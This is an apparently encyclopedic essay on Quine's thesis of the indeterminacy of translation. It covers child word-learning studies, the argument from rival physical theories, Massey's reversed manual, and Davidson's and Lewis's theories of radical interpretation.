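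Barner and colleagues also describe evidence that bears on Quine's example of the five oxen, in which a Japanese noun might name a kind of stuff. Researchers asked who had more of something when one person had many small items and the other had a few large ones. Japanese speakers judged keys by number and sugar by volume, as English speakers do, although Japanese grammar gave them no cue. English speakers also judged "furniture" by number, although it is a mass noun. So a noun can have the grammar of "water" and still apply to separate things. A translator could still claim that the Japanese word for keys names a kind of stuff, but he would have to add a rule that "more" means "in more units" when used with that word.

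The wax kidney shows that people do not all generalise new words in the same way. An English-speaking linguist in Japan who relied on her own habits might mistake a word for wax for the name of a kidney-shaped object. She could discover the mistake by showing a Japanese speaker a plaster kidney and asking whether the word applied.

### Learning over many occasions

Children can also learn a word by comparing the occasions on which they hear it. If a child hears "rabbit" once beside a rabbit and a bucket, and later beside a rabbit and a tree, she can rule out the bucket and the tree. Blythe and colleagues asked whether this could work even if infinitely many meanings came to mind each time.

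Their model starts with two assumptions. The word's true meaning is always among those the learner considers, and every wrong meaning has some chance of *not* coming to mind. The learner keeps only the meanings she has considered on every occasion so far, and she has learned the word when one is left. In the simplest version, she considers wrong meaning number *m* with a fixed probability *a*ₘ each time, independently of the others. The chance that this meaning survives *t* occasions is *a*ₘ to the power *t*. The chance that she has learned the word is therefore

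L(*t*) = (1 − *a*₁ᵗ)(1 − *a*₂ᵗ)(1 − *a*₃ᵗ) …

with one factor for each wrong meaning. They proved that the word is learnable in a finite time exactly when the sum of the survival chances, *a*₁ᵗ + *a*₂ᵗ + *a*₃ᵗ + …, shrinks to zero as *t* grows. Here "learnable in a finite time" means that, however small a proportion of learners one is willing to see fail, some finite number of occasions is enough for the rest.

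This can happen even if the learner only slightly prefers some meanings over others. In one of their examples, *a*ₘ is 0.99 divided by *m* to the power 0.01. The most tempting wrong meaning comes to mind 99% of the time, the next ones almost as often, and the average number considered on each occasion is infinite, yet the learner will succeed. Once nearly everyone has learned the word, the few who have not are mostly still stuck on the most tempting wrong meaning, so the proportion who have failed after *t* occasions is roughly 0.99ᵗ, which falls to 1% after about 460 occasions. If the most tempting wrong meaning came to mind only half the time, and the rest became less tempting at the same rate or faster, learners would need far fewer occasions.

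However, learning can fail if the preferences are too weak. This can happen when there are infinitely many possible meanings and the probabilities fall only logarithmically, although in one example the problem would appear only with more than about 10¹⁸ meanings. The first assumption is less important. In simulations, a learner who tracked how often each meaning came to mind could succeed even if the true meaning came to mind less than half the time, provided it was more likely to do so than any other.

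The second assumption fails for any wrong meaning that always comes to mind. Its probability is 1, so its factor in the formula is always 0 and the learner never learns the word. Blythe and colleagues accept that Quine's alternatives have this effect if the learner considers every meaning that fits. They conclude that she must find "rabbit" more plausible than "undetached rabbit parts" from the start.

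They also suggest that a strange meaning might do no harm, because a learner who thinks of undetached rabbit parts will also think of rabbits, and by the time she has ruled out rabbits, she will also have ruled out rabbit parts. This helps when she is learning "bucket" with a rabbit nearby, but not when she is learning "rabbit", because then she never rules out rabbits.

A learner in this model can still settle on "rabbit" if she sometimes fails to think of rabbit parts. But then she has ruled out the parts because they did not occur to her, not because anyone used the word when no rabbit parts were there. The modellers also choose the true meaning in advance. If they had chosen undetached rabbit parts, a child who always preferred whole rabbits would have got the word's meaning wrong, even though she would have used it on the same occasions as everyone else.

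### From shared biases to reference

Even if all children generalised words for complex objects in the same way, it would not follow that these words determinately refer to whole objects. The table shows what a child should choose in the blicket test on several views of what "blicket" applies to.

| "Blicket" applies to | Child should choose |
|---|---|
| Metal | The loose pieces |
| Whole objects of this kind | The plastic T |
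| Brief stages of such objects | The plastic T |
| Undetached parts of such objects | The plastic T |
| The fusion of all such objects | The plastic T |
| The feature such objects share | The plastic T |

The children's choices are strong evidence that "blicket" does not mean metal. They do not distinguish among the other five possibilities, because the loose pieces are neither undetached parts of a blicket nor stages of one. Testing more children, or children who speak other languages, would not change this.

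Research on infants goes further, because it concerns how children see the world before they learn words for it. Barner and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched three balls go into a box. When the infants could find only one or two, they kept searching for the rest. Infants evidently expect a hidden ball to go on existing. A translator who prefers stages can redescribe this, as he did with the farmer's goat, but the infants' behaviour gives him no reason to mention stages.

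Someone could therefore argue that shared biases help fix what words mean. Blythe and colleagues note that languages adapt to the people who learn them, so a word's meaning would change if no learner could guess it. If each generation looks for names of whole objects, that helps explain why "rabbit" is used as it is. A philosopher who thinks a word refers to whatever best explains its use will then conclude that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

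Quine could accept almost all of this evidence. He believed that people inherit standards of similarity, without which no child could extend a word from one rabbit to another. He would count the bias towards whole objects as a cause of people's dispositions to speak. The rival translation manuals he describes are supposed to fit those dispositions whatever their cause. On his view, the bias explains why a linguist writes "rabbit" in her dictionary and never considers "undetached rabbit part", but it does not make her dictionary the only correct one.

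This reply requires a more complicated explanation. To predict which things a child will call a blicket, even a translator who favours parts has to rely on the boundaries of whole objects, as with "white gavagai", and then add that the word refers to something else. In most sciences, that would be a good reason to think the simpler explanation was true. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had no good reason to treat the study of language differently.

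## Is the translation of a whole language indeterminate or only uncertain?

In *Word and Object*, Quine listed what the linguist can achieve by watching people and asking them to agree or disagree with sentences:

- She can translate observation sentences such as "Gavagai", with ordinary inductive uncertainty.
- She can translate the words for "not", "and" and "or".
- She can recognise stimulus-analytic sentences, which no brief experience would make people reject, and sentences of the opposite kind, which no brief experience would make them accept.
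- She can find out whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, as "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" do, although this does not tell her how to translate them.

These results leave most of the language untranslated. She may know that everyone always accepts a sentence without knowing whether it means that 2 + 2 = 4 or that there have been black dogs. If she becomes fluent, she can translate every occasion sentence, including "Bachelor", but she cannot directly check her translations of what people say about their ancestors, their debts or the causes of thunder.

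### Analytical hypotheses

To go further, the linguist guesses how parts of the foreign sentences correspond to English words and constructions. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. They can be about what an ending or a change of word order does, and need not match one word with one word.

Ideally, the hypotheses respect all four results. They reproduce the translations she has already established, and they turn a sentence that the foreign community always accepts into one that English speakers always accept. She can make exceptions, but the stranger the belief a translation attributes to people, the more reason she has to suspect it. If her best dictionary turns a sentence that everyone in the community firmly believes into "All rabbits are men reincarnate", Quine would let her keep this translation only if avoiding it required much more complicated hypotheses.

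The linguist could be wrong to translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit". Quine held in 1960 that "Gavagai" has a stimulus meaning for the speaker and "Rabbit" has one for the linguist, and that these are roughly alike or not, whatever she guesses. But if she decides that a certain ending marks the plural, he thought there was no such "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

Quine illustrated the difference with a report of islanders who call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and apparently no equally short one for half-brothers alone. An observer can establish this from assent and dissent, so it is a real difference between their language and English. But if someone claimed, based on a translation manual, that the islanders conceived of the world differently, Quine would doubt that the claim had a clear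 meaning.

### Why success in conversation is not enough

Successful conversations can't favour a linguist's translation manual over a rival that fits all the same speech dispositions, because both manuals would lead her to expect the same replies. For sentences that she cannot check independently, Quine wrote, a lack of mishaps proves nothing because "mishap is impossible". After years of bargaining and arguing with the help of her manual, she will naturally think it is correct, though she has a reason to revise it when conversations go badly.

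The linguist's later evidence also depends on her earlier choices, as it did when she asked whether one gavagai was the same as another. She can challenge people's statements and even ask whether two sentences mean the same, but she interprets all the answers using the hypotheses she is trying to confirm.

Bilinguals often feel that a sentence and its translation express a single idea. Quine was willing to grant that both correspond to a single condition of the bilingual's nerves. Even then, he argued, each bilingual would have only a private translation manual. Another bilingual could have a conflicting manual and still speak both languages exactly as the first does, except when translating.

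Quine also acknowledged that, as a practical matter, nobody can pair infinitely many sentences one at a time, so the linguist needs a manageable number of words and rules. Dolan found it discouraging that Quine treated this as a limit on the linguist, because speakers face the same limit and still understand sentences they have never heard. How they do so is a fact about them, and a translation manual is worse if it gets this wrong. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine came close to agreeing when he advised the translator against attributing a grammar that children could not learn.

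*Word and Object* says that there can be no doubt that rival translation manuals would fit everything speakers are disposed to say. It doesn't prove this, and argues only that the sentences an observer can check are too few to settle the translation of the rest. Quine gave a different argument ten years later.

### Rival theories and rival translations

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers had mistaken "gavagai" for the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute it by solving the example. In this paper he began his argument with physics instead.

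The background to this argument is his view that observations test theories as wholes. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as they expected from Newton's theory. Some kept the theory but gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury also did not move as expected, they looked for another planet and found none, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory. The observations alone did not show which belief was at fault in either case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can keep almost any part of a theory by adjusting other parts, and different adjustments produce different theories that fit the same observations.

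Quine made the stronger claim that rival theories could fit all *possible* observations. If we attach every observation sentence to every place and date, whether or not anyone was there to look, some of the resulting sentences will be true. Quine thought two theories could agree with all of these truths and still contradict each other.

Newton's physics gives a simple example. According to theory A, the material universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. According to theory B, it drifts steadily in one direction. Under Newton's laws, no observation could reveal the drift, because the observers and their instruments would be drifting too.

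Quine then imagined translating the theory of a physicist who speaks a wholly unknown language. His argument has six steps:

1. The translator begins by matching the foreigner's observation sentences with her own.
2. To translate his theoretical sentences, she needs analytical hypotheses. What justifies them is essentially that they make the observations implied by his theory come out right.
3. Theories A and B imply the same observations, so matching observations cannot show which of them he holds.
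4. Her own beliefs don't settle the matter, because she can believe A and still take him to believe B.
5. New experiments don't help, because A and B fit every result equally well.
6. Questions don't help either. She has to ask them in his language, and she can interpret both the questions and his answers in accordance with either translation.

Suppose the foreign physicist says something about the universe that an ordinary manual translates as "It is at rest". A rival manual adds the same drift to every absolute velocity he mentions, so it translates his remark as "It is drifting". We can measure only the differences between velocities, and these are the same in both manuals. A translator who believes A will think he is right if she uses the ordinary manual and wrong if she uses the rival.

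Quine accepted that a translator might sometimes have good reason to attribute one theory to the foreigner rather than another. Theory A might allow shorter and more direct translations than theory B. Or both might require such convoluted rules that she would do better to attribute some other theory, or none. His argument depends on a case in which A and B work about equally well, each awkward at different points, and he said only that we can imagine one. The Newtonian example is not such a case, because the rival manual is just the ordinary one with an extra complication.

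How much indeterminacy follows depends on how much observation leaves unsettled in physics. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most speculative parts of physics unsettled has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine thought it also left ordinary traits of ordinary bodies unsettled, so he extended the conclusion to everyday talk about those bodies.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine later nearly gave up the premise that theories could fit all the same observations and still contradict each other. He counted theories that fit the same observations as rivals if one could not translate them into each other sentence by sentence. If theories A and B are compatible, a translator could believe both. A manual that attributes A to a foreigner and one that attributes B would then not have to conflict over whether his beliefs are true, but they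 would still attribute different beliefs to him.

### Chomsky's objection

In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Noam Chomsky responded to *Word and Object* by objecting that the problem Quine had found in translation was ordinary underdetermination. Any body of data fits more than one theory, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat meaning differently. In *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005), Raatikainen separates Quine's claim that conflicting translations can fit all observable data, which Chomsky could accept, from his claim that there is no fact about which is right.

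In his *Replies*, Quine wrote that Chomsky had missed the point. He agreed that all possible data leave both physics and translation open, and that linguists, like physicists, have to answer questions from within the theory they have adopted. But he held that there is no higher standard than physics by which to judge a physical theory. Once physicists adopt theory A over a rival B that fits the same data, they regard B as false. A translator who also adopts A still has to choose between translation manuals, and A does not determine which one is correct. Quine held that translation stays open even given "the whole truth about nature" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

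In the Newtonian example, A and B differ on whether the universe is drifting. One manual attributes A to the foreigner and the other attributes B, but both are compatible with the same facts about where everything is and how it moves, including the particles in his brain. Quine inferred that no physical fact can make one manual right and the other wrong.

That inference relies on Quine's behaviourism, because the foreigner's brain or surroundings might otherwise favour one manual. In his 1970 paper, Quine denied that learning more about the physiology of thought would uncover the missing fact. He argued that one can expect a distinct mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state without expecting one behind every distinction people can express in ordinary talk about minds. That caution is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether believing A and believing B are genuinely distinct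 states, which is what Quine and his critics disagree about.

Quine's reply also assumes that the whole truth about nature contains no truths about meaning. Chomsky could answer that linguistics is a science too, and that a good theory of language would be part of that truth and would specify what the foreigner meant. Quine's physicalism and behaviourism together rule this out. His reply explains clearly how indeterminacy would differ from underdetermination, but it gives readers who reject those premises little reason to think that translation is indeterminate.

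### Gaps in the arguments

In 1986 Robert Kirk posed a dilemma for the argument from rival theories, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On that argument, matching observation sentences doesn't determine how to translate a theory. If such matches are the only facts that bear on translation, the theory's translation is already indeterminate, and rival theories in physics add nothing to the case for indeterminacy. If other facts also bear on translation, rival theories A and B could imply the same observations without being equally good translations.

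For example, the foreign physicist might describe the universe with the same words for "still" and "drifting" that he uses for boats, which would be some evidence about which theory he holds. A defender of Quine could answer that the translator can translate those everyday words differently too. But that answer relies on the freedom to reinterpret words, which Quine had defended with the "gavagai" example, and the new argument was not supposed to need that example.

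Dolan had found a different gap in *Word and Object*. Quine let a bilingual translate occasion sentences by comparing their stimulus meanings for that one person, but a single bilingual can be unreliable. If a bilingual man caught a rabbit when he was twelve, "Gavagai" and "There's an animal of the sort I caught when I was twelve" might have the same stimulus meaning for him. Dolan concluded that Quine's rule must require the sentences to match for *all* bilinguals. The rule can then translate every occasion sentence only if each has an English counterpart with the same stimulus meaning for every bilingual.

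Dolan asked why bilinguals should agree so well. People can become bilingual without help from other bilinguals, and Quine held that questioning speakers of the foreign language does not settle how to translate sentences like "Bachelor". An inborn way of organising language might explain the agreement. But it would have to be strong enough to make bilinguals agree about occasion sentences and weak enough to leave the rest of the language indeterminate, and Dolan saw no reason to expect that. He thought it more plausible that learners are guided by evidence missing from Quine's list. If so, the full evidence might settle translation even if the evidence on the list does not, and the indeterminacy doctrine does not follow from Quine's analysis.

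Quine had a partial answer to Dolan's criticism. He had already said that his four results did not cover all the available evidence, and his thesis concerns *all* speech dispositions. A learner who lives among the speakers finds out whom they know, and they correct her mistakes for years, but this is still evidence about behaviour. The criticism does damage Quine's case for the thesis, because pointing out how little a few kinds of check settle doesn't establish how much the whole of a community's verbal behaviour would settle.

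### The search for two complete manuals

These disputes would matter less if someone could produce two complete translation manuals that fitted all the evidence and still conflicted. Quine had no such pair to offer because, he explained, linguists know each language through one system of translation, which they inherited or worked out with great effort. To construct a rival, someone would have to repeat all that work without the usual hints from interpreters.

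Gilbert Harman suggested a small example from mathematics, which Quine discussed in 1970. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and 3 is a member of it. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after 0 as the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 is {4} and 3 is not a member of it. Arithmetic works equally well on both definitions, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's definition and false on Zermelo's.

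Harman and Quine both recognised that this example is limited. Outside set theory, "3 is a member of 5" is nonsense, so the translations differ only on a sentence that already lacked a clear truth value. The Newtonian example has a similar weakness. Many people would say that if no observation could reveal whether the universe drifts through absolute space, there is no fact about whether it does. Quine needed rival translations of sentences that speakers clearly understand and believe.

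Gerald Massey proposed rival manuals for an entire language. The linguist from earlier, who has "Evet" and "Yok" the wrong way round, can detect the mistake only because people seem to reject sentences they have just volunteered. A manual like Massey's removes this clue by treating volunteered remarks as denials. The table shows how it would describe a conversation held while a rabbit runs past.

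| What happens | Ordinary manual | Reversed manual |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker volunteers "Gavagai" | He asserts that there is a rabbit | He denies that there is no rabbit |
| The linguist asks "Gavagai?" | "Is it true that there is a rabbit?" | "Is it true that there is no rabbit?" |
| The speaker answers "Evet" | "Yes" | "No" |

The reversed manual translates every statement as the negation of its ordinary translation. A statement ordinarily translated as "There's a rabbit and it's white" becomes "Either there's no rabbit or it isn't white". The manual also swaps "all" and "some". Because the method is systematic, it covers statements that nobody has ever made.

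The two manuals conflict sentence by sentence, but they probably don't differ over what the speaker is telling people. Someone who denies that there is no rabbit gives his listeners the same reason to look for one as someone who asserts that there is. *Indeterminacy and Assertion* (Jackman, 2000) connects Massey's argument with the view that an utterance gets its force, such as being an assertion, from the speaker's attitude to an independently specified content. On that view, the claim that people assert things is only ever a hypothesis, although it fits their behaviour very well. Someone who instead thinks that asserting is itself a way of behaving can reject the reversed manual.

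Critics have also disagreed about whether Massey's manuals are examples of Quine's thesis. Kirk argued that they are not, and that translation is determinate. Hitchcock defended the manuals against Kirk's objections in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1992), and argued in *Permutation or Translation* (1995) that *Word and Object* contains two very different versions of the thesis.

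The reversed manual does not fit the version of the thesis in which one rearranges a single speaker's sentences without changing his dispositions. When a rabbit runs past, an English speaker accepts "There's a rabbit" and rejects "There's no rabbit", so exchanging these sentences changes his verdicts. The manual fits the version about translating between languages better, but only if the linguist may choose, as part of her manual, which word counts as "yes".

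If Quine allowed that, he would undermine his own starting point, because he held that rival manuals agree about observation sentences, and the reversed manual disagrees with the ordinary one even about "Gavagai". In a footnote to the 1970 paper, Quine conceded that deciding what to count as signs of assent and dissent was already something like a small analytical hypothesis. If there is no fact about which signs express assent and which express dissent, there is also no fact about which stimulations belong to the affirmative half of a stimulus meaning and which to the negative half.

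Even earlier, a translator must decide what counts as a sentence or a verdict. Dolan pointed out that all of Quine's tests apply to sentences, yet Quine gave no behavioural test for what a sentence is. If a translator could make these decisions freely, stimulus meaning would be as indeterminate as everything else. Hockney, in *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975), argued that Quine's argument does make the concept of stimulus meaning empty, and that Quine's thesis is inconsistent with his realism.

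Quine could resist this conclusion by arguing that behaviour shows which word means "yes", because people agree with what they have just said and act on what they accept. But the same evidence counts against the reversed manual, so Quine could not use that manual as an example and also treat stimulus meanings as facts.

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that accepting manuals like Massey's would make the indeterminacy thesis trivial. He imagines a computer program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very useful, because a secretary could cross out the extra words. If usefulness made a manual correct, this one would be correct, even though people would really be using the ordinary manual. Bostrom adds that Quine never specified exactly what counts as evidence for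 a manual, so the thesis is equally vague.

The lack of an uncontested example is only weak evidence that translation is determinate, since few people have reason to spend years on a second manual for a language they can already translate. But Quine claimed that such manuals are possible, and nobody has shown how to construct one. For the reference of words, the proxy argument provides a method that works for any language and a proof that it preserves the truth of every sentence. There is no comparable method for translating sentences. It would have to keep the usual translations of observation sentences and fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of what they say about their debts or ancestors. Even if someone found such a method, Chomsky could still say that only one of the two manuals was right.

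## Do assumptions about rationality and the world narrow the choice?

Two translation manuals may both fit everything people say, even though one makes the speakers sound sensible and the other makes them sound mad. Quine thought a translator should use the first because it made conversation easier. The American philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett went much further, holding roughly that people have beliefs and mean things by their words only to the extent that others could make sense of them as reasonable. If so, a manual that makes its speakers sound mad may be false as well as awkward to use.

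### Davidson and the sentences a speaker holds true

In what Davidson called radical interpretation, an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker believes and what his sentences mean, from evidence that presupposes neither. She builds a theory that gives the condition under which each of his sentences is true, rather than a translation manual. For a German speaker, the theory would imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

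An interpreter can't list a truth condition for every sentence a speaker might utter, so her theory starts from a limited number of statements about words, for example that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together these imply that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson took this method from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had relied on translation to define truth. Davidson wanted to explain meaning through truth, so he couldn't assume the interpreter already knew which sentences translate which.

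On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proceeds roughly as follows:

1. She records which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. He holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Monday, for instance, while it is raining near him.
2. She assumes for the time being that he is right, and writes down that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.
3. She checks this on other occasions, divides his sentences into words, and tries out statements about what each word refers to or applies to.
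4. She revises the theory until it fits all his sentences as well as possible, and allows him mistakes where these make him easier to understand.

The third step excludes some true but useless statements. One is that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, which holds only because snow is white and grass is green. A theory on which "Schnee" refers to grass will fail when the speaker uses the word in front of snow.

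Davidson rejected behaviourism and was content to start from an attitude, that of holding a sentence true. An interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or what he believes. The speaker holds it true because of both its meaning and his beliefs, so the interpreter has to separate the two. Davidson set out this problem in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), which takes decision theory as a guide to solving it.

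Decision theory has a similar problem in interpreting choices. Suppose Ann and Ben each count carrying an umbrella as a loss of 4 units. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 2 and counts a soaking as a loss of 10 units. Ben thinks the chance is 1 in 10 but counts a soaking as a loss of 50. Each expects to lose 5 units by leaving the umbrella at home, so both take one, and an observer can't tell who thinks rain is more likely and who minds getting wet more. She can find out by offering each of them, for 3 units, a ticket worth 10 units if it rains. Ann will buy it, because she values it at 5, and Ben will refuse, because he values it at 1. If people choose consistently, an observer who sees enough of their choices can work out both what they expect and what they want.

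### Charity

Davidson's interpreter separates belief from meaning with the principle of charity, the rule that she should interpret the speaker as largely right and reasonable. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959. Quine used a version of it when he advised translators to distrust a manual that attributes silly beliefs to people.

One of Davidson's examples needs no foreign language. Two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but on a yawl the smaller mast is further back. His friend can interpret the remark in two ways:

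| | What he means by "yawl" | What he believes about the boat | His remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Yawl | It is a yawl | False |
| Odd meaning | Ketch | It is a ketch | True |

In an example from Donald Davidson, a ketch sails by and a man calls it a yawl. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from the friend he is talking to. Davidson thought the unusual use of the word was more probable if the man has good eyesight and a clear view of the masts. If the boat is far off in a haze, a mistake about the boat seems more likely. His friend could also ask him to draw a yawl to help find out how he uses the word.

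The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the speaker's beliefs should be consistent with each other, and he should mostly be responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. Charity doesn't require her to interpret him so that as many of his beliefs as possible are true. If a man says "Gavagai" in front of a lifelike model of a rabbit, he is easier to understand if he has mistaken it for a rabbit than if "gavagai" applies to models.

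Davidson argued that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. She can't say that a speaker is wrong about rabbits unless she knows he is talking about rabbits, and she can know this only if many of his other beliefs about them make sense to her. This is convincing as an account of how interpretation has to start. It is less obvious that the speaker must therefore be largely right, since an interpreter might need an assumption that is false. Davidson's answer depends on the further claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs than an ideal interpreter could find.

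### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Charity doesn't reduce the number of acceptable interpretations to one. Davidson accepted the argument from proxies, which replaces every object with another and leaves the truth of every sentence unchanged. In his example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

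Davidson also thought that sometimes nothing settles whether a speaker means something unusual by a word or has a false belief. Suppose a woman often applies "blue" to things that others call green, such as emeralds. One interpreter takes her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green. Another takes her to mean blue and to believe, falsely, that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that either interpreter could carry on successfully by sticking to their choice.

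Davidson compared the choice between rival interpretations to the choice between temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but this doesn't make its freezing point indeterminate or unreal. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The conversion changes the numbers but preserves which of two things is hotter and whether one difference in temperature is twice another. Davidson thought that rival interpretations likewise describe the same pattern in what a person says and does, so he rejected Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning.

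*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) examines this comparison separately for reference and for truth, and the results differ. The comparison is good for reference, because a proxy rule converts one interpretation into the other just as the formula converts temperatures, and every sentence keeps its truth value. But Davidson has to accept that what both interpretations describe does not include the fact that "Rome" refers to Rome, just as the number 32 belongs to a scale and not to the water.

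The comparison with temperature scales works less well for the emerald. The woman's remark is true on one interpretation and false on the other, whereas changing the scale never affects whether water is frozen. Davidson can answer that her belief and her meaning change together, so both interpretations predict the same remarks. But then the interpreter's choice determines whether she is mistaken about emeralds, which most people would consider a fact about her.

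Ties like this are also rarer than the example suggests. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", the second interpreter has to give her false beliefs about much of what she sees, and charity counts heavily against that. If she uses colour words like everyone else except when she talks about emeralds, perhaps somebody has misinformed her about gems. Charity leaves a tie only in cases between these two, such as a speaker who calls emeralds and some bluish-green things "blue" and hesitates over others.

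### Lewis and the whole truth about Karl

Lewis thought Davidson had left out some of the constraints on interpretation. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows nothing about the mind or language of a man called Karl but knows every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what would have happened if things had been different. From these facts, she must work out what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean.

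No one could have all this information, and Lewis wasn't proposing a method of research. He wanted to know how far the physical facts *determine* the rest. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, desired or meant, so that wherever the physical facts leave something open, it is indeterminate. Quine could have agreed with that assumption. Lewis added six principles that connect the physical facts to the mental ones:

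- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves his body.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity.** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
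- **Manifestation.** Unless he has a reason to deceive, the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express things he believes.
- **Triangle.** He has the same beliefs and desires whether one states them in his language or in the interpreter's.

Lewis took these principles from what everyone assumes about people. He excluded specialised scientific findings, because a theory based on those might no longer be about belief and desire in the ordinary sense.

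Lewis read Davidson as starting with the sentences Karl holds true and using charity, generativity and the triangle principle to work out Karl's beliefs and meanings together. Lewis objected that this pays too little attention to what people do apart from speaking. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour and everything that has happened to him, and to treat his speech as just more behaviour. Only then would he assign truth conditions to Karl's sentences.

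Lewis gave Karl a language that looks like pig Latin, in which "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present. Suppose that when a lion comes near, Karl climbs a tree, pulls his son up after him and shouts "Ionlay!" to his neighbours.

1. The interpreter concludes from his climbing, and from the lion in full view, that he believes a lion is present and wants everyone to escape.
2. She concludes that he shouts "Ionlay!" because he wants his neighbours to believe that there is a lion. If he also avoids shouting it when there isn't one, and expects the same of them, the principle of truthfulness supports giving the sentence that truth condition.
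3. By the triangle principle, the belief she states as "A lion is present" is the one Karl would express as "Ionlay!"

This order of work could also help with the emerald. If the woman picks green thread to match the stone, she has evidently seen its colour correctly, so the odd meaning becomes more likely.

However, the principle of rationalization narrows the choice less than one might expect, because one can describe almost any action as reasonable by adjusting a belief and a desire together. Karl's climbing makes sense if he wants to live and believes that lions catch people on the ground, but it makes equally good sense if he wants a lion to eat him and believes that lions eat only people in trees. Charity excludes the second description, because Karl has seen what lions do and has no reason to believe that.

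### What Lewis left indeterminate

Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what the words in them refer to. Given Quine's examples, he thought it was hopeless to deny this unless something besides generativity constrained the choice. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits all six principles. A compulsive thief may have desires so confused that several interpretations are equally good compromises.

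But Lewis refused to accept that two quite different sets of beliefs, desires and truth conditions could both fit every principle perfectly. He wrote that no one had given a convincing example, and that a proof would only persuade him "that we have not yet found all the constraints." He called this a credo, and it is hard to treat as an argument, since any counterexample would become a reason to look for a seventh principle. It isn't empty, though, because a new principle would have to be something people already take for granted about each other, and a critic could show that nothing of that kind separates the two interpretations.

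In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised the theory so that Karl's beliefs depend on the scheme of interpretation that works best for his kind, normally human beings, rather than the one that would work best for him alone. He compared Karl to a faulty mass-produced calculator. If an internal state counts as storing a particular number in normal calculators of that model because of what it does in them, it counts as storing that number in the faulty one too, even if it does something different there. If several schemes tie for best and conflict over Karl, his beliefs are indeterminate to that extent. Lewis suggested that one could then credit him only with what the schemes agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns to him.

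### Natural properties

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) explains the problem raised by Putnam's argument about cats and cherries. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because his other words already refer to things. But if *all* our words referred to whatever would make our total theory true, any consistent theory would be true in a world with enough objects, because some assignment of objects to words would make it true. Scientists could be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something else must limit what words refer to.

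His candidate was what he called eligibility. Some classes of things share a real likeness, while others are arbitrary collections. The properties that physics treats as basic, such as mass and charge, rank highest. Other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of the basic ones. Silver things rank above metal things, which rank above green things. "Grue" things rank well below all of these. In one version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example, they are green things before a certain date and blue things after it. Even grue things rank above most of the countless classes that nobody has had any reason to name.

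The best interpretation balances making our theory true against giving our words eligible referents. A word can still refer to something arbitrary if people use it that way, as philosophers do with "grue".

The small world of a rabbit, a dog and a stone illustrates this. On the ordinary interpretation, "is an animal" applies to the rabbit and the dog, and "is white" applies to the rabbit and the stone. Each pair has something in common. On the new interpretation, "is white" applies to the rabbit and the dog, a pair that is no worse, but "is an animal" applies to the dog and the stone, which share hardly anything except that neither is a rabbit. The ordinary interpretation is therefore better overall.

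The margin is smaller for Quine's rule that pairs each object with the rest of the universe. "The universe minus a cat" takes only a few more words to define than "a cat". Every term needs those extra words under Quine's rule, so the ordinary interpretation is still the better choice, but that is a small difference to base all of reference on.

Eligibility does little to settle what "gavagai" refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Lewis's theory as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. In a footnote, however, Lewis wrote that rabbit stages, rabbit parts and the fusion of all rabbits seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He was trying to show that a well-supported theory could still be false, and for that he had to exclude wild interpretations but not these. *Lewis on magnetism* makes the related point that Putnam's paradox concerns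 whether sentences are true, not what their individual words refer to.

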